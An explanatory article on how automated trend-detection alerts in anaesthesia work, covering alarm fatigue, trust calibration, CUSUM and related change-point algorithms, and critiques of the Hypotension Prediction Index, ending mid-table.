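# Trust in Automated Clinical Trend Detection: What Anaesthesiologists Need to Understand About Algorithmic Alerts

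## What is automated trend detection, and what does trusting it mean?

Automated trend detection is software that follows a patient's vital signs, such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen level, during surgery or intensive care. It alerts the clinician when these signs change course or when it calculates that they will. For decades, monitors have sounded an alarm when a reading goes too high or too low. Trend detection tracks how the readings change over time, so it can detect deterioration while each reading still looks acceptable. Because an alert can be wrong, the anaesthesiologist has to decide, often within seconds and while doing other work, whether to act on it.

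### What the anaesthesiologist watches

A patient under general anaesthesia cannot report chest pain or breathlessness, so the anaesthesiologist depends on measurements. The monitor typically shows the electrocardiogram (ECG, the heart's electrical trace), heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation (the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, which a finger clip measures) and the carbon dioxide in each exhaled breath. It usually also shows breathing rate, breath volume, temperature and the concentration of anaesthetic gas.

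The anaesthesiologist gives drugs and fluids, adjusts the ventilator, watches the surgical field for blood loss, talks with the surgeon and keeps the record, so they only glance at the monitor. They learn little from a glance. Tscholl, Handschin and colleagues (2019), in *It's not you, it's the design*, point out that blood pressure, pulse rate and oxygen saturation can all read 95 on the same screen. The clinician has to read the figures one after another and combine them mentally to understand the patient's condition. Yang's University of British Columbia thesis, *Adaptive trend change detection and pattern recognition in physiological monitoring*, starts from the same problem, that monitors now collect more data than even an expert can watch at once.

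Situation awareness suffers. An article from ESAIC, the European society for anaesthesiology and intensive care, divides this into noticing what is happening to the patient, making sense of it, and foreseeing what comes next. Ordinary monitors help mainly with noticing. Foreseeing is left to the anaesthesiologist, who may extrapolate a trend to judge how the patient will be in a few minutes. Monitors rarely help with that, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia Monitoring and Surveillance* (Shaw and Safavi, 2025).

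### A heart rate that climbs inside its limits

A patient's heart rate stays around 80 beats a minute for the first hour of an abdominal operation. At 10:00 it starts to climb by about one and a half beats every minute, and by 10:20 it has reached 110, still below the upper alarm limit of 120. The patient may be bleeding somewhere the surgeon cannot see, or the anaesthetic may be too light.

A threshold alarm sounds when a single measured value crosses a preset limit, so here it stays silent for the twenty minutes. If the climb continued at the same pace, the alarm would sound at about 10:27, by which time a bleeding patient could have lost a lot of blood.

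The opposite failure could easily have come earlier in the same operation. Suppose the surgeon used electrocautery, which seals vessels with an electric current and disturbs the ECG. The monitor showed a heart rate of 150 and the alarm sounded, although the patient's heart was still beating 80 times a minute. A false reading like this, caused by equipment, is called an artefact. Or suppose the first incision raised the heart rate to 124 for half a minute before it settled by itself. The reading was correct, but nobody needed to act on it.

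Lowering the limit to 105 would catch the climb at 10:17, but the alarm would also sound for many more harmless crossings in other patients. Clinicians often widen the limits instead to reduce the number of alarms, which delays the detection of real trouble. In *Adaptive Change Point Detection for Respiratory Variables*, Yang, Dumont and colleagues (2005) object that preset thresholds ignore differences between patients and changes during the operation. A rate of 110 is a large change for a patient who started at 80 but a small one for a patient who arrived feverish at 105.

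The trend is the direction and speed of change, here a rise of 1.5 beats per minute each minute, as distinct from the current value of 110. The change point is the moment the signal departs from what its recent history predicts, here 10:00. Software cannot identify a change point as it happens, because it needs several readings to distinguish a real change from ordinary fluctuation, and a first reading of 82 or 83 could be either.

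A detection alert reports that a change has already begun. In this patient it might come at 10:06, with the heart rate at 89. A prediction alert reports that a defined event is likely within a stated time. For instance, an alert at 10:12 might warn that the heart rate will probably pass 120 within fifteen minutes. The anaesthesiologist can check a detection alert immediately by looking back along the heart rate graph, but must decide whether to trust a prediction alert before anything on the screen can confirm it. If treatment then stops the rise, nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

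### What clinicians learned from threshold alarms

Clinicians come to any new alert with years of experience of older ones, and that experience is mostly bad. *TrendFinder* (Tsien, 2000), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports the best-known figures, which come from a children's intensive care unit. A trained observer sat at one bedside at a time for a total of 298 hours and recorded every alarm and the bedside nurse's judgement of it. The observer recorded 2,942 alarms, about one every six minutes. Of these, 86% were false, meaning that the reading did not reflect the patient's condition, and another 6% were accurate but called for no action. The remaining 8% mattered, or less than one alarm an hour.

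Nearly half of the false alarms came from a faulty data connection to the pulse oximeter, the device that measures oxygen saturation. Tsien worried that this had inflated the rate, so the observer returned for another 32 hours after the fault had gone. Of the 262 alarms in that period, 225 were false, again 86%. This makes the figure more reliable than it first looks, although it still describes weekday working hours in one unit with 1990s monitors. It also does not apply directly to the operating room. Anaesthetised patients move less than children in intensive care, which removes one source of artefact, but electrocautery adds another.

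Tsien found that 92% of alarms were false or clinically insignificant, and later intensive care figures are no better. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, puts the share as high as 85 to 99%.

Tsien's data provide much less evidence about the other weakness, alarms failing to sound during a deterioration. The observer also looked for acute problems that set off no alarm and recorded none. This is only weak reassurance, because alarms with limits tight enough to sound every six minutes will miss few sudden changes, and the observer might not have counted a slow climb within those limits as an acute problem.

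Alarm fatigue occurs when people hear alarms so constantly that they grow less sensitive to them and respond late or not at all. Some switch the alarms off. Tsien cites a survey by McIntyre in which 460 of 789 anaesthetists said they had deactivated an alarm at some time.

Tscholl and colleagues asked 120 anaesthesia physicians and nurses, nearly all of them at the University Hospital Zurich, an open question about the most common problems with monitoring in their daily work. Eighteen per cent mentioned setting alarm limits, 15% false alarms, 13% artefacts and 10% alarm fatigue by name. One participant said that "frequent false alarms lead to ignoring of alarms." The most frequent complaint, from 34%, was about how the monitor presents information, and tangled or broken cables (24%) were also a more common complaint than false alarms.

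In a second step, 25 anaesthesiologists rated statements drawn from the interviews. Sixty-four per cent agreed that artefacts make it harder to assess the situation, 56% that information overload makes it difficult to get a quick overview, and 88% that human factors such as tiredness cause critical information to go unnoticed. The interviewers had told participants that they were developing a new kind of patient display, which may have steered some answers towards screen design. Even allowing for this, these clinicians struggled as much with getting an overview as with noise, so more alerts of the familiar kind would not help them much.

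Anaesthesia alarms have been slow to change. Raymer, Bergström and Nyce (2012), in *Anaesthesia monitor alarms*, found that most still used simple preset thresholds even though the technology for better alarms existed. They partly blamed lawsuits and competition between manufacturers, which make it hard to argue that a monitor with fewer alarms could be safer. Thirteen years later, Shaw and Safavi count few commercial anaesthesia monitors that use artificial intelligence. For low blood pressure during surgery, they name only one machine-learning predictor in widespread clinical use, the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), a commercial score from 0 to 100. Most anaesthesiologists therefore still think of a threshold alarm when they hear the word "alarm".

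### How to say how good an alert is

Three measures recur in almost every study of alerts. Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger an alert. If ten patients in a month have a climbing heart rate because of hidden bleeding, and the system alerts for nine of them, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of event-free periods in which the system gives no alert. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that coincide with, or are followed by, a real event. If the system gave 30 alerts that month, including one for each of those nine patients, and the other 21 were false, its PPV is 30%.

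A PPV is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a real event. The alarms in Tsien's study have a PPV of 14% if every alarm triggered by an accurate reading counts as a real event, and 8% if only the clinically relevant ones do.

At the bedside, clinicians can judge a system's PPV much more easily than its sensitivity. Each detection alert soon proves right or wrong, so anyone who works with the system for a few weeks gets a feel for its PPV, but a missed event produces no alert to judge.

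### Trust, compliance and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard account of trust in machines, defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by being wrong. This attitude may not show in behaviour. An anaesthesiologist may fully believe an alert and still not respond because both hands are busy with the airway. Response rates are therefore a rough measure of how much clinicians trust alerts.

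Lee and See argue that a person's trust should match what the system can do and how reliable it is in the situation at hand. They call this match calibration, and it means that higher trust is not always better. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene after the automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

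Trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See call the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between parts of a system its specificity (unrelated to the accuracy measure of the same name). In Tsien's data, when staff were not handling the patient, 74% of alarms from the arterial line, a tube in an artery that measures blood pressure continuously, were based on an accurate reading. Only 8% of ECG heart rate alarms were, and they made the same sound. A nurse who distrusted the whole monitor would have been right to doubt the heart rate alarms, but would also have doubted blood pressure alarms that were usually based on accurate readings.

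People can also trust an alert system in two separate ways, which Meyer (2004) called compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Researchers still use these terms. Compliance is acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance is taking the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. The idea grew out of an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which participants only partly adjusted their responses to how valid the warnings were. Lee and See use "reliance" more loosely, for any dependence on automation, but Meyer's narrower sense is the useful one for alerts.

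In the patient with the climbing heart rate, compliance means looking for blood loss when the alert comes at 10:06. Reliance means leaving the heart rate graph unchecked between 10:00 and 10:06 because no alert has come. Reliance is easy to overlook because it involves no visible action, but many clinicians want to be able to rely on a monitor this way. One of Tscholl's interviewees described the ideal monitor: "If there is no message displayed on the monitor, everything is fine." No present system justifies that reliance. Software that warns only of low blood pressure, for example, can correctly give no alert while the oxygen saturation falls.

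### Three conditions for trust

Lee and See argue that, to keep their trust in automation at the right level, people need to know what it is for, how it works and how well it performs. They get most of this information from the display. This implies three conditions for an alert in the operating room.

- The system communicates the change intuitively, so that a clinician with a second to spare grasps which vital sign is moving and in which direction.
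- The clinician understands how the system detected the change. This cannot mean following every calculation, since for Lee and See trust matters most where complete understanding is impractical. It means knowing enough to tell when the system is likely to be wrong, for example during electrocautery, and what it does not watch.
- Someone has shown that the alert improves care.

Evidence that a system meets one of these does not show that it meets the others. Anaesthesiologist Mark Ansermino's research group in Vancouver built trend-detection software called iAssist. *Algorithms & software for intelligent patient monitoring* (Brouse, 2007) reports a test of it in 38 operations. Clinicians found it intuitive and easy to use. They rated more than half of the 868 changes it detected as clinically significant and fewer than 7% as artefacts. This is a far better record than the alarms Tsien counted,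 though the setting and the measure were different. The ratings show that the software found changes clinicians cared about, but not that any patient did better because of it.

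## How does an algorithm decide that a vital sign has changed?

iAssist, like many trend detectors, works by forecasting. Yang, whose thesis describes the methods behind it, compares each new reading with the value that the patient's recent history predicts. The calculation has five steps. The software cleans the signal, forecasts the next value, subtracts the forecast from the reading that arrives, adds up these differences over time, and gives an alert when the sum passes a limit.

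The algorithm has to detect a change online, using only the readings that have arrived so far. *Change Point–Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation* (2026) contrasts this with offline detection, which divides a finished recording into segments. Offline detection is much easier because the recording also shows what came after the change. In *Pattern Recognition in Intensive Care Online Monitoring*, Fried, Gather and Imhoff ask for detection that is both fast and correct, but waiting for more readings delays an alert while making it more reliable.

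### Adding up small errors

A plain average of all past readings would make a poor forecast, because a reading from an hour ago would count as much as the latest one. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent readings more weight. After each reading $x_t$, the software moves its forecast $F_t$ part of the way towards that reading:

$$F_{t+1} = F_t + w\,(x_t - F_t)$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. With a $w$ of 0.2, if the forecast is 80 and the reading is 85, then the next forecast is 81. The latest reading has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.128, so the last three readings make up about half of the forecast.

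The difference between reading and forecast, $e_t = x_t - F_t$, is the forecast error. A single error may be ordinary fluctuation. Several errors in the same direction mean more, and the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, adds them up:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

Here $k$ is the allowance, the amount of error the software ignores at each reading. The software gives an alert when $C$ passes the limit $h$.

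Suppose a patient has a baseline heart rate of 80, and the algorithm uses an allowance of 1.5 and a limit of 15. To keep the arithmetic simple, the baseline stays at 80 rather than adjusting to new readings.

| Reading | Reading − 80 − 1.5 | C |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 79 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 84 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 86 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 87 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| 88 | 6.5 | 19 |

The alert comes at 88, far below any usual alarm limit. The allowance cancels the harmless reading of 81. Without the zero in the formula, a long stable period would push the sum far below zero, and a real rise would have to make up that deficit before it could trigger an alert. To detect falls, the software keeps a second sum with the signs reversed.

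With the same settings and one reading a minute, the alert comes at 10:06 for the patient whose heart rate rises by 1.5 beats per minute every minute from 10:00. The sum is exactly 15 at 10:05 and 22.5 at 10:06.

The allowance also determines which changes the test detects fastest. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) gives Page's formula in a form that includes the size of the expected change. Rearranging it shows that $k$ should be half that size. An allowance of 1.5 therefore suits a lasting rise of 3 beats. It will still detect a rise of 20, but a larger allowance would permit a lower limit and so a slightly earlier alert.

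### One bad reading is enough

Suppose the sum is at zero and electrocautery produces a single false reading of 110. That reading adds 28.5, nearly twice the limit, and the alert sounds at once. The method is designed to accumulate weak evidence over many readings, but it is also very sensitive to one large error, so the software has to clean the signal first.

The simplest cleaning rules reject readings that a body could not plausibly produce. Heinrichs (2026), in *Testing for Stable Intervals in Non-Stationary Time Series*, applies such rules to mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) in 250 surgical recordings. He deletes any jump of more than 20 mmHg between two readings taken two seconds apart, along with values below 30 or above 220 mmHg, and fills short gaps with a moving average over about a minute. This is reasonable for research on stored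 data but would be risky in a live alert, because a pressure of 25 mmHg may come from a disturbed sensor or from cardiac arrest, and a filled gap looks like stable pressure.

A median filter needs no such limits. It replaces each reading with the middle value of the last few, which removes a lone 110 among readings near 80. But it also delays the alert. With a median of three, the filter outputs the 84 in the worked example only when the 86 arrives, so the alert comes one reading later. The filter also fails when electrocautery lasts for many readings, because most of the last few readings are then false.

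Operating rooms often measure heart rate in more than one way, and Yang's hybrid median filter combines the readings from the ECG, the pulse oximeter and the arterial line. If electrocautery drives the ECG reading to 150 while the other two still read 80 and 81, the median is 81. This works only when most of the sources are accurate, and many patients have no arterial line to provide a third reading.

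Tsien instead used machine learning to train her TrendFinder software to recognise artefacts in readings from a neonatal intensive care unit. She also proposed readjusting a finished model's thresholds before using it on a different population. Hospitals would probably need that step, since a newborn's movements and a surgeon's electrocautery disturb a signal in different ways.

### A rise that never triggers an alert

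A fixed baseline soon becomes outdated. If the anaesthetic deepens and the heart rate settles at 70, a detector that still uses 80 as its baseline will keep reporting a fall. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) baseline adapts to such changes, but it can also adapt to a deterioration, which the detector may then miss.

Suppose the heart rate rises by 0.2 beats per minute with each reading, and the forecast is an EWMA with a weight of 0.2. At each reading the forecast makes up a fifth of its error while the heart rate moves 0.2 further away, so each error is 0.8 times the previous one plus 0.2. The errors run 0.2, 0.36, 0.49 and so on, settling at 1.0, where the forecast rises as fast as the heart rate. That is below the allowance of 1.5, so the sum never leaves zero. After 200 readings the heart rate has risen from 80 to 120 without an alert, whereas a plain threshold alarm set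 at 120 would sound at the next reading. In a real patient, random fluctuation might push the sum over the limit at some point, but only by chance.

In general, the forecast error settles at the drift per reading divided by the weight. With these settings, any drift slower than 0.3 beats per reading goes undetected. A small, sudden rise can also go undetected. If the heart rate jumps by 5 beats and stays there, the sum reaches 9.4 and then falls as the forecast catches up. With a fixed baseline, the same jump would have triggered an alert at the fifth reading.

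A smaller weight helps to detect slow drift. At a weight of 0.05, the error from the same drift would approach 4.0, and the alert would come at the 27th reading, after a rise of about 5 beats. But the forecast also adjusts more slowly to harmless changes. After a jump, it needs about 14 readings to close half the gap, compared with 3 at a weight of 0.2, and during that time it may alert to a change the anaesthesiologist made on purpose.

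*Real-time algorithm for changes detection in depth of anesthesia signals* applies a different method to the bispectral index (BIS), a score from brain activity that runs from near 100 in an awake patient down to 0, with 40 to 50 ideal for surgery. The baseline is the mean of all readings since the last detected change, so it moves slowly. The forgetting happens in the running sum, where a reading from halfway back to that change counts half as much as the latest. The allowance is 10 points and the limit is 20. In half of 22 recorded operations, this forgetting made the alert more than thirty seconds earlier.

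The algorithm then ran live in 78 operations, where the clinician judged each change. Of these, 69% were correct detections, 26% false alerts and 5% misses, which gives a PPV of 73% and a sensitivity of 93%. Both figures are probably too high. The clinician usually counted an alert as correct if a change in drug dose followed, but the alert itself may have prompted that change. A miss was counted only if the clinician noticed a change that the software had not detected.

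### Adjusting to each patient

No single combination of weight and allowance suits every patient. Under anaesthesia, one child's heart rate may vary by one or two beats per minute and another's by six, so an error of 5 would be unusual for the first child but not for the second.

Yang, Dumont and Ansermino (2006), in *Adaptive Change Detection in Heart Rate Trend Monitoring in Anesthetized Children*, address this with an adaptive Kalman filter. A Kalman filter corrects its forecast after every reading, much as an EWMA does, but it calculates the weight instead of keeping it fixed. In the simplest case

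$$K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the uncertainty of the forecast and $R$ the noise in the readings, both as variances. If the two are equal, the filter moves halfway towards each new reading. If the readings are nine times as uncertain as the forecast, it moves only a tenth of the way. An ordinary Kalman filter needs someone to supply the noise levels beforehand. The adaptive version estimates them from the patient's own signal and keeps revising them, so it adjusts to differences between patients and also to changes during the operation.

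The method also includes an EWMA predictor that switches between two weights, so older readings count more at some times than at others. A CUSUM on the forecast errors then finds the change points. On recorded clinical data, Yang and colleagues found that the algorithm detected changes sooner than Trigg's method, an older technique that compares the smoothed forecast error with its usual size. The algorithm also detected changes better than clinicians did in real time, though that comparison somewhat favours the software because it had only one signal to follow.

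A less obvious drawback of adaptation is that it can hide a steady trend. The model in Yang's thesis for frequently measured signals includes the slope as well as the level. Once such a filter has estimated that the heart rate is climbing by 1.5 beats a minute, it forecasts that the climb will continue, and its forecast errors shrink towards zero. It can produce an alert when a climb begins and again when it stops, but not in between. If the patient was already bleeding when monitoring started, the climb may become the baseline.

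A blood pressure cuff may inflate only every five minutes. If the sum needs four high or low readings, as in the worked example, the alert comes at least fifteen minutes after the change. For signals measured this rarely, Yang's thesis uses a hidden Markov model. *Online pattern recognition based on a generalized hidden Markov model* (Yang, Dumont and Ansermino, 2010) applies this kind of model to vital signs during surgery. The model assumes that the pressure is always following one of a few patterns, such as steady, rising or falling. The pattern is "hidden" because nobody can observe it directly. The model includes the probability that each pattern will follow the current one, and with every reading it updates the probability that each pattern is the current one.

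Suppose the algorithm assigns a 90% probability to "steady" and 10% to "falling". The next cuff reading is 8 mmHg lower, a drop that is five times as likely in a falling pattern as in a steady one. The probability of "falling" rises to 36%. A second such drop raises it to 74%, ignoring the chance that the pattern switched between readings. Two readings are therefore enough for a usable estimate, and the clinician gets a probability as well as an alert. The estimate depends on the probabilities built into the model, which may not fit an unusual patient.

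An algorithm can also use how long a pattern typically lasts. *An Adaptive Cusum Test Based on a Hidden Semi-Markov Model* (Yang, Dumont and Ansermino, 2006) adds this information for cuff pressure and reports better detection than with a standard CUSUM on both simulated and clinical signals. *Identification of physiological shock in intensive care units* (Kendall, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a related but much larger model, which uses vital signs and laboratory results from 33,924 intensive care encounters at the Mayo Clinic to estimate the probability that a patient is bleeding internally. The model allows for physiological changes from before admission, so it can account for patients who were already deteriorating when the first reading arrived.

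A CUSUM alert can also have more than one level of certainty. *A Cusum-Based Multilevel Alerting Method for Physiological Monitoring* (Yang, Dumont and Ansermino, 2010) tests the sum against more than one limit. If the worked example had a second, higher limit of 25, the reading of 88 would give a low-certainty alert. A further reading of 89 would take the sum to 26.5 and raise the certainty. Before alerting, the software also checks the shape of the change against a set of rules.

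In recordings from 20 operations, the method got the direction right for 89 to 95% of the changes that two experienced anaesthesiologists had marked, depending on the vital sign. Its certainty levels mostly agreed with theirs. Those percentages cover only changes the experts had marked, so they don't measure how many alerts were false. The clinicians' ratings of iAssist in live use are more informative about false alerts.

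### Matching a described pattern

A CUSUM detects a change but does not identify its cause. Template systems instead start with a description of the pattern a particular problem produces across several signals at once.

*Knowledge-Based Trend Detection and Diagnosis* (Haimowitz, 1994) describes TrenDx, a program developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that stores descriptions of patterns in vital signs as trend templates. Each template divides a pattern into phases of uncertain length and gives a simple curve for every signal in every phase. One template describes an adequate baroreceptor response, in which the heart reflexively speeds up as blood pressure falls. Another describes a fault in the circulation during hand ventilation with oxygen.

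TrenDx fits competing templates to the data and measures the average percentage error of each. If MAP readings of 76, 72 and 68 mmHg follow a steady 80, a template that stays at 80 is off by about 11% on average, while one that falls by 4 mmHg per reading fits exactly. TrenDx treats a faulty trend as significant when, over time, it matches the data better than the expected trend does. It also tries different timings for each phase, so it can report when the fall began. Bull later built a real-time monitor on the same idea, described in *Diagnostic Process Monitoring with Temporally Uncertain Models* (2002).

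SENTINEL applies templates to anaesthesia. Lowe, Jones and Harrison designed it to imitate how clinicians diagnose problems from trends in several signals, and they describe it in *The graphical presentation of decision support information in an intelligent anaesthesia monitor* (2001). It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A rise in heart rate of 10 beats per minute over five minutes might count as a "significant rise" to degree 0.5, and a rise of 20 to degree 1. The software combines these degrees into a score for how well the patient fits the pattern. This avoids an abrupt cut-off, such as ignoring a rise of 14 but treating a rise of 15 as fully significant.

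Templates are closer to clinical reasoning than a CUSUM is, and an anaesthesiologist can read one and disagree with it. They also make some artefacts easier to dismiss, because a false ECG rate rarely comes with the matching fall in blood pressure. But someone has to write every template, so a complication that nobody has described won't have one, whereas a CUSUM would still detect the change in heart rate.

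### Fixing the false alarm rate in advance

With most detectors, the designer picks a limit and then finds out how many false alarms it causes, a number that can vary greatly between patients. In *Prediction of Critical Pulmonary Shunts in Infants*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2016) instead chose a false alarm rate first, then built a test intended to keep to it in every patient.

One detector predicts sudden falls in blood oxygen during lung surgery on infants. The surgeon sometimes asks for only one lung to be ventilated, and blood passing through the other lung then picks up no oxygen, which is called a pulmonary shunt. The pulse oximeter detects the fall late because blood takes tens of seconds to travel from the lungs to the finger. The detector uses exhaled carbon dioxide, breath volume and breathing rate, which the anaesthesia machine already measures. From these it recognises the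 change in the lungs and gives an alert before the oximeter shows the fall in saturation.

A physiological model describes how exhaled carbon dioxide should behave with and without a shunt. Both versions contain unknown quantities that vary between infants, such as the metabolic rate. Estimating them from noisy readings would introduce errors that differ between patients. Ivanov and colleagues transform the data so that the test for a shunt does not depend on these unknowns. The test uses a ratio that has the same statistical distribution in every infant without a shunt, so they can set a limit that the ratio exceeds in 1% of tests when there is no shunt.

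A second test starts from the opposite assumption, that there is a shunt. If the two tests agree, the detector gives an alarm or stays silent. If the data fit neither assumption, or fit both, it warns that the model is probably wrong or the evidence insufficient. Few of the other detectors described here can report an inconclusive result.

The detector also limits the effect of artefacts. The test treats a missing reading as one more unknown and removes its influence. The detector makes no decision when more than half the readings of one ventilator pressure are missing, because other readings from the same machine are then often wrong. If the breathing rate suddenly departs from its usual setting, the detector doubles the alarm limit. Measures like these reduced false alarms in an earlier set of patients from 2.15 to 1.21 an hour without reducing the number of detections.

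In 61 infants with a shunt, the detector caught about 85% of the falls in oxygen, on average 90 seconds before the pulse oximeter showed them. In 314 patients without a shunt, it averaged 0.95 false alarms an hour, and only a few patients had more than three an hour. A CUSUM detector with a similar average false alarm rate gave several patients more than five an hour. This CUSUM had to estimate the physiological model's unknowns, which the new test avoids, so the comparison is not evidence against the simple sum in the worked example.

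The surgical records contained 167 patients with shunts, but the analysis excluded those whose oxygen fell in the first fifteen minutes or while the detector lacked data, so the 85% applies only to periods when the detector could work. If an infant had several alarms, the analysis used the one closest to two minutes before the fall, so the 90 seconds is an average over alarms in a favourable range. An alarm also counted as true if saturation dropped by two percentage points within the next ten minutes, even in patients without a shunt. The even spread of false alarms across patients is stronger evidence for the design than the detection rate is.

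### Change-point methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent statistical work, mostly outside medicine, addresses several weaknesses of the basic CUSUM. One weakness is that the allowance ties the test to a particular size of change. Fan and colleagues build on an algorithm that runs Page's calculation for all sizes of change at once. The algorithm discards candidate change points that can never become the best explanation, so the computation per reading grows only slowly as the record gets longer.

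Fan and colleagues' method is designed for readings that resemble their neighbours. Standard methods assume that fluctuations are independent, but a heart rate that is a little high now will probably still be high five seconds later, so a chance rise keeps adding to the sum as a real change would. The designer must either accept more false alerts or raise the limit and wait longer to detect real changes. Fan and colleagues first subtract the part of each reading that the previous ones predict. If 80% of each fluctuation carries over to the next reading, a sustained jump of 10 beats per minute appears as 10 in the first corrected value and 2 in each later one, which shows how little new information closely spaced readings contain. The method did better than standard tests on correlated simulated data, but its practical trial used telecommunications equipment.

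An average can also stay the same while the signal changes in other ways, for instance when the normal variation in heart rate disappears. A CUSUM of the mean cannot detect this. Boniece, Horváth and Trapani (2025), in *Sequential Monitoring for Distributional Changepoints Using Degenerate U-Statistics*, compare the whole distribution of new readings with that of a baseline sample. Their method can therefore detect a change in spread or shape as well as in level. Their theory assumes that readings are independent and that the baseline contains no change, and neither assumption can be relied on in an operating room. Their multivariate application used data from a compressor on a metro train.

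Many of these methods have difficulty establishing a baseline. *Variance component score test for multivariate change point detection* (2026) notes that a short period before the change makes it hard to estimate what is normal, especially for several signals together. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) tracks patients' daily mobility, so it can use a run-in of fourteen days. It then limits the chance of a false positive to 20% over any seven-day window and starts a new run-in after each detection. An anaesthesiologist has only minutes to establish a baseline, including the induction of anaesthesia, when almost every vital sign changes.

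Heinrichs's test could help find a usable baseline because it searches for a stable period rather than a change. He asked whether each of his 250 surgical recordings contained ten minutes in which the underlying MAP stayed between 65 and 80 mmHg. The test found evidence of such a period in 51 or 70 of them, depending on how he calibrated it. The other patients may also have been stable, because a steady pressure of 90 mmHg lies outside the band and the test, which was conservative in most of his simulations, may have missed some stable periods. It also analyses complete recordings, so it cannot yet be used to decide when a monitor should start.

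Slow changes remain a problem for neural networks. *Change Point Detection for Physiological Monitoring* (Tjepkema, 2024) tested a neural network on wearable-sensor data from 52 patients on hospital wards. The network found 70% of the change points that staff had marked, and 44% of its detections were correct. One version found a gradual change in a test signal, but too late to count. Staff disagreed more about gradual changes than about sudden ones, so it is partly unclear what the network should have found.

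### What to find out about a detector

An anaesthesiologist should be able to find out four properties of any product, whether it is a simple CUSUM or a commercial score such as the Hypotension Prediction Index, but does not need to follow the mathematics.

The software compares the patient's readings with a baseline, which may be a fixed value, the patient's own readings from the last few minutes, or a model built from other patients. When the software sets the baseline matters, as does whether it resets the baseline after an alert. If it does reset, and the patient's heart rate stays at 110 after the alert, the software will treat 110 as that patient's normal rate.

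A forecast's memory is how far back readings still influence it, and it is more useful to measure this in minutes than in number of readings. For the patient whose heart rate climbs by 1.5 beats a minute, an EWMA forecast with the weight, allowance and limit used above gives an alert at 10:07 if it receives one reading a minute. If it receives one every five seconds with the same settings, the heart rate rises by only 0.125 beats between readings, the error settles at about 0.6, and no alert ever comes. A hospital that connects the same software to a faster monitor without adjusting the settings could lose the alert.

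The limit determines the balance between false alerts and delay. A useful description of the limit gives more than "high sensitivity". It includes the expected number of false alerts per hour, which patients that figure comes from, and how much it varied between them. An average of one false alert an hour is tolerable if every patient has about one, but much less so if most have none and a few have six.

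A detector misses some changes because of these settings, as with the slow drift, and others because of its inputs. A heart rate detector may miss bleeding in a patient on beta-blockers, drugs that hold the heart rate down. Data cleaning can hide a real emergency that looks like an artefact. A detector may also suspend its decisions when data are missing. Unless the screen shows this, the clinician cannot tell whether there are no alerts because the patient is stable or because the detector has paused.

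## What does the Hypotension Prediction Index detect that a blood pressure alarm does not?

The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) is the most studied hypotension predictor. It warns that mean arterial pressure (MAP) is likely to fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Patients who spend longer below that level during surgery have higher rates of kidney injury, heart damage and death afterwards, although nobody knows how much of this the low pressure causes. An ordinary MAP alarm can also give early warning if it is set a little higher, for instance at 72 mmHg. The index is worth having only if it detects something that this alarm does not, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether it does.

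### From a pressure wave to a score

With an arterial line, each heartbeat appears on the monitor as a wave of pressure. Mukkamala, Schnetz and colleagues (2025), in *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction*, describe what the HPI does with it. The software takes the latest 20 seconds of the wave and calculates 23 features, which are numbers that describe it. The height of the peak or the steepness of the rise could be such a feature. A logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a fixed weight $b_i$, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. On a scale from 0 to 100, the usual form is

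$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{23}x_{23})}}$$

A sum of 0 gives a score of 50, and a sum of about 1.7 gives 85, the default alarm limit.

Edwards Lifesciences, the maker, keeps the index's 23 features secret. Hatib and colleagues, who introduced the index in 2018, chose them after searching 3,022 single features and about 2.6 million combinations. They used records from over 1,000 intensive care patients and nearly 700 surgical patients, so the baseline is a model built from other people's data, mostly recorded outside the operating room. Each score uses only 20 seconds of data, so it can't directly show whether the pressure has been falling for ten minutes or has been steady at the same level.

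### How the developers chose their examples

This kind of model learns from examples already sorted into two groups, here readings that came before low blood pressure and readings that did not. In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) examined how Hatib and colleagues had sorted their readings.

- For an example of coming hypotension, the developers looked for at least a minute with the MAP below 65 mmHg and took the reading from 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier. That reading could have any MAP.
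- For an example without hypotension, they looked for 30 unbroken minutes with every MAP above 75 mmHg, at least 20 minutes away from any hypotension. They took the reading in the middle.

The middle reading falls within the 30 minutes, so its MAP is also always above 75. Every example with a MAP below 75 therefore came from a patient who was about to become hypotensive. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics* (Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London, 2022) gives a case that the rules exclude: the MAP is 70 now and 80 15 minutes later. Anaesthesiologists see this all the time, but the model was not trained on such cases.

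Ten invented readings illustrate how this affects measured accuracy. The predictor is a crude one that alerts whenever the MAP is below 75.

| MAP now | Next 15 minutes | Result of the rule | Among the developers' examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | Falls below 65 | Correct alert | Yes |
| 72 | Falls below 65 | Correct alert | Yes |
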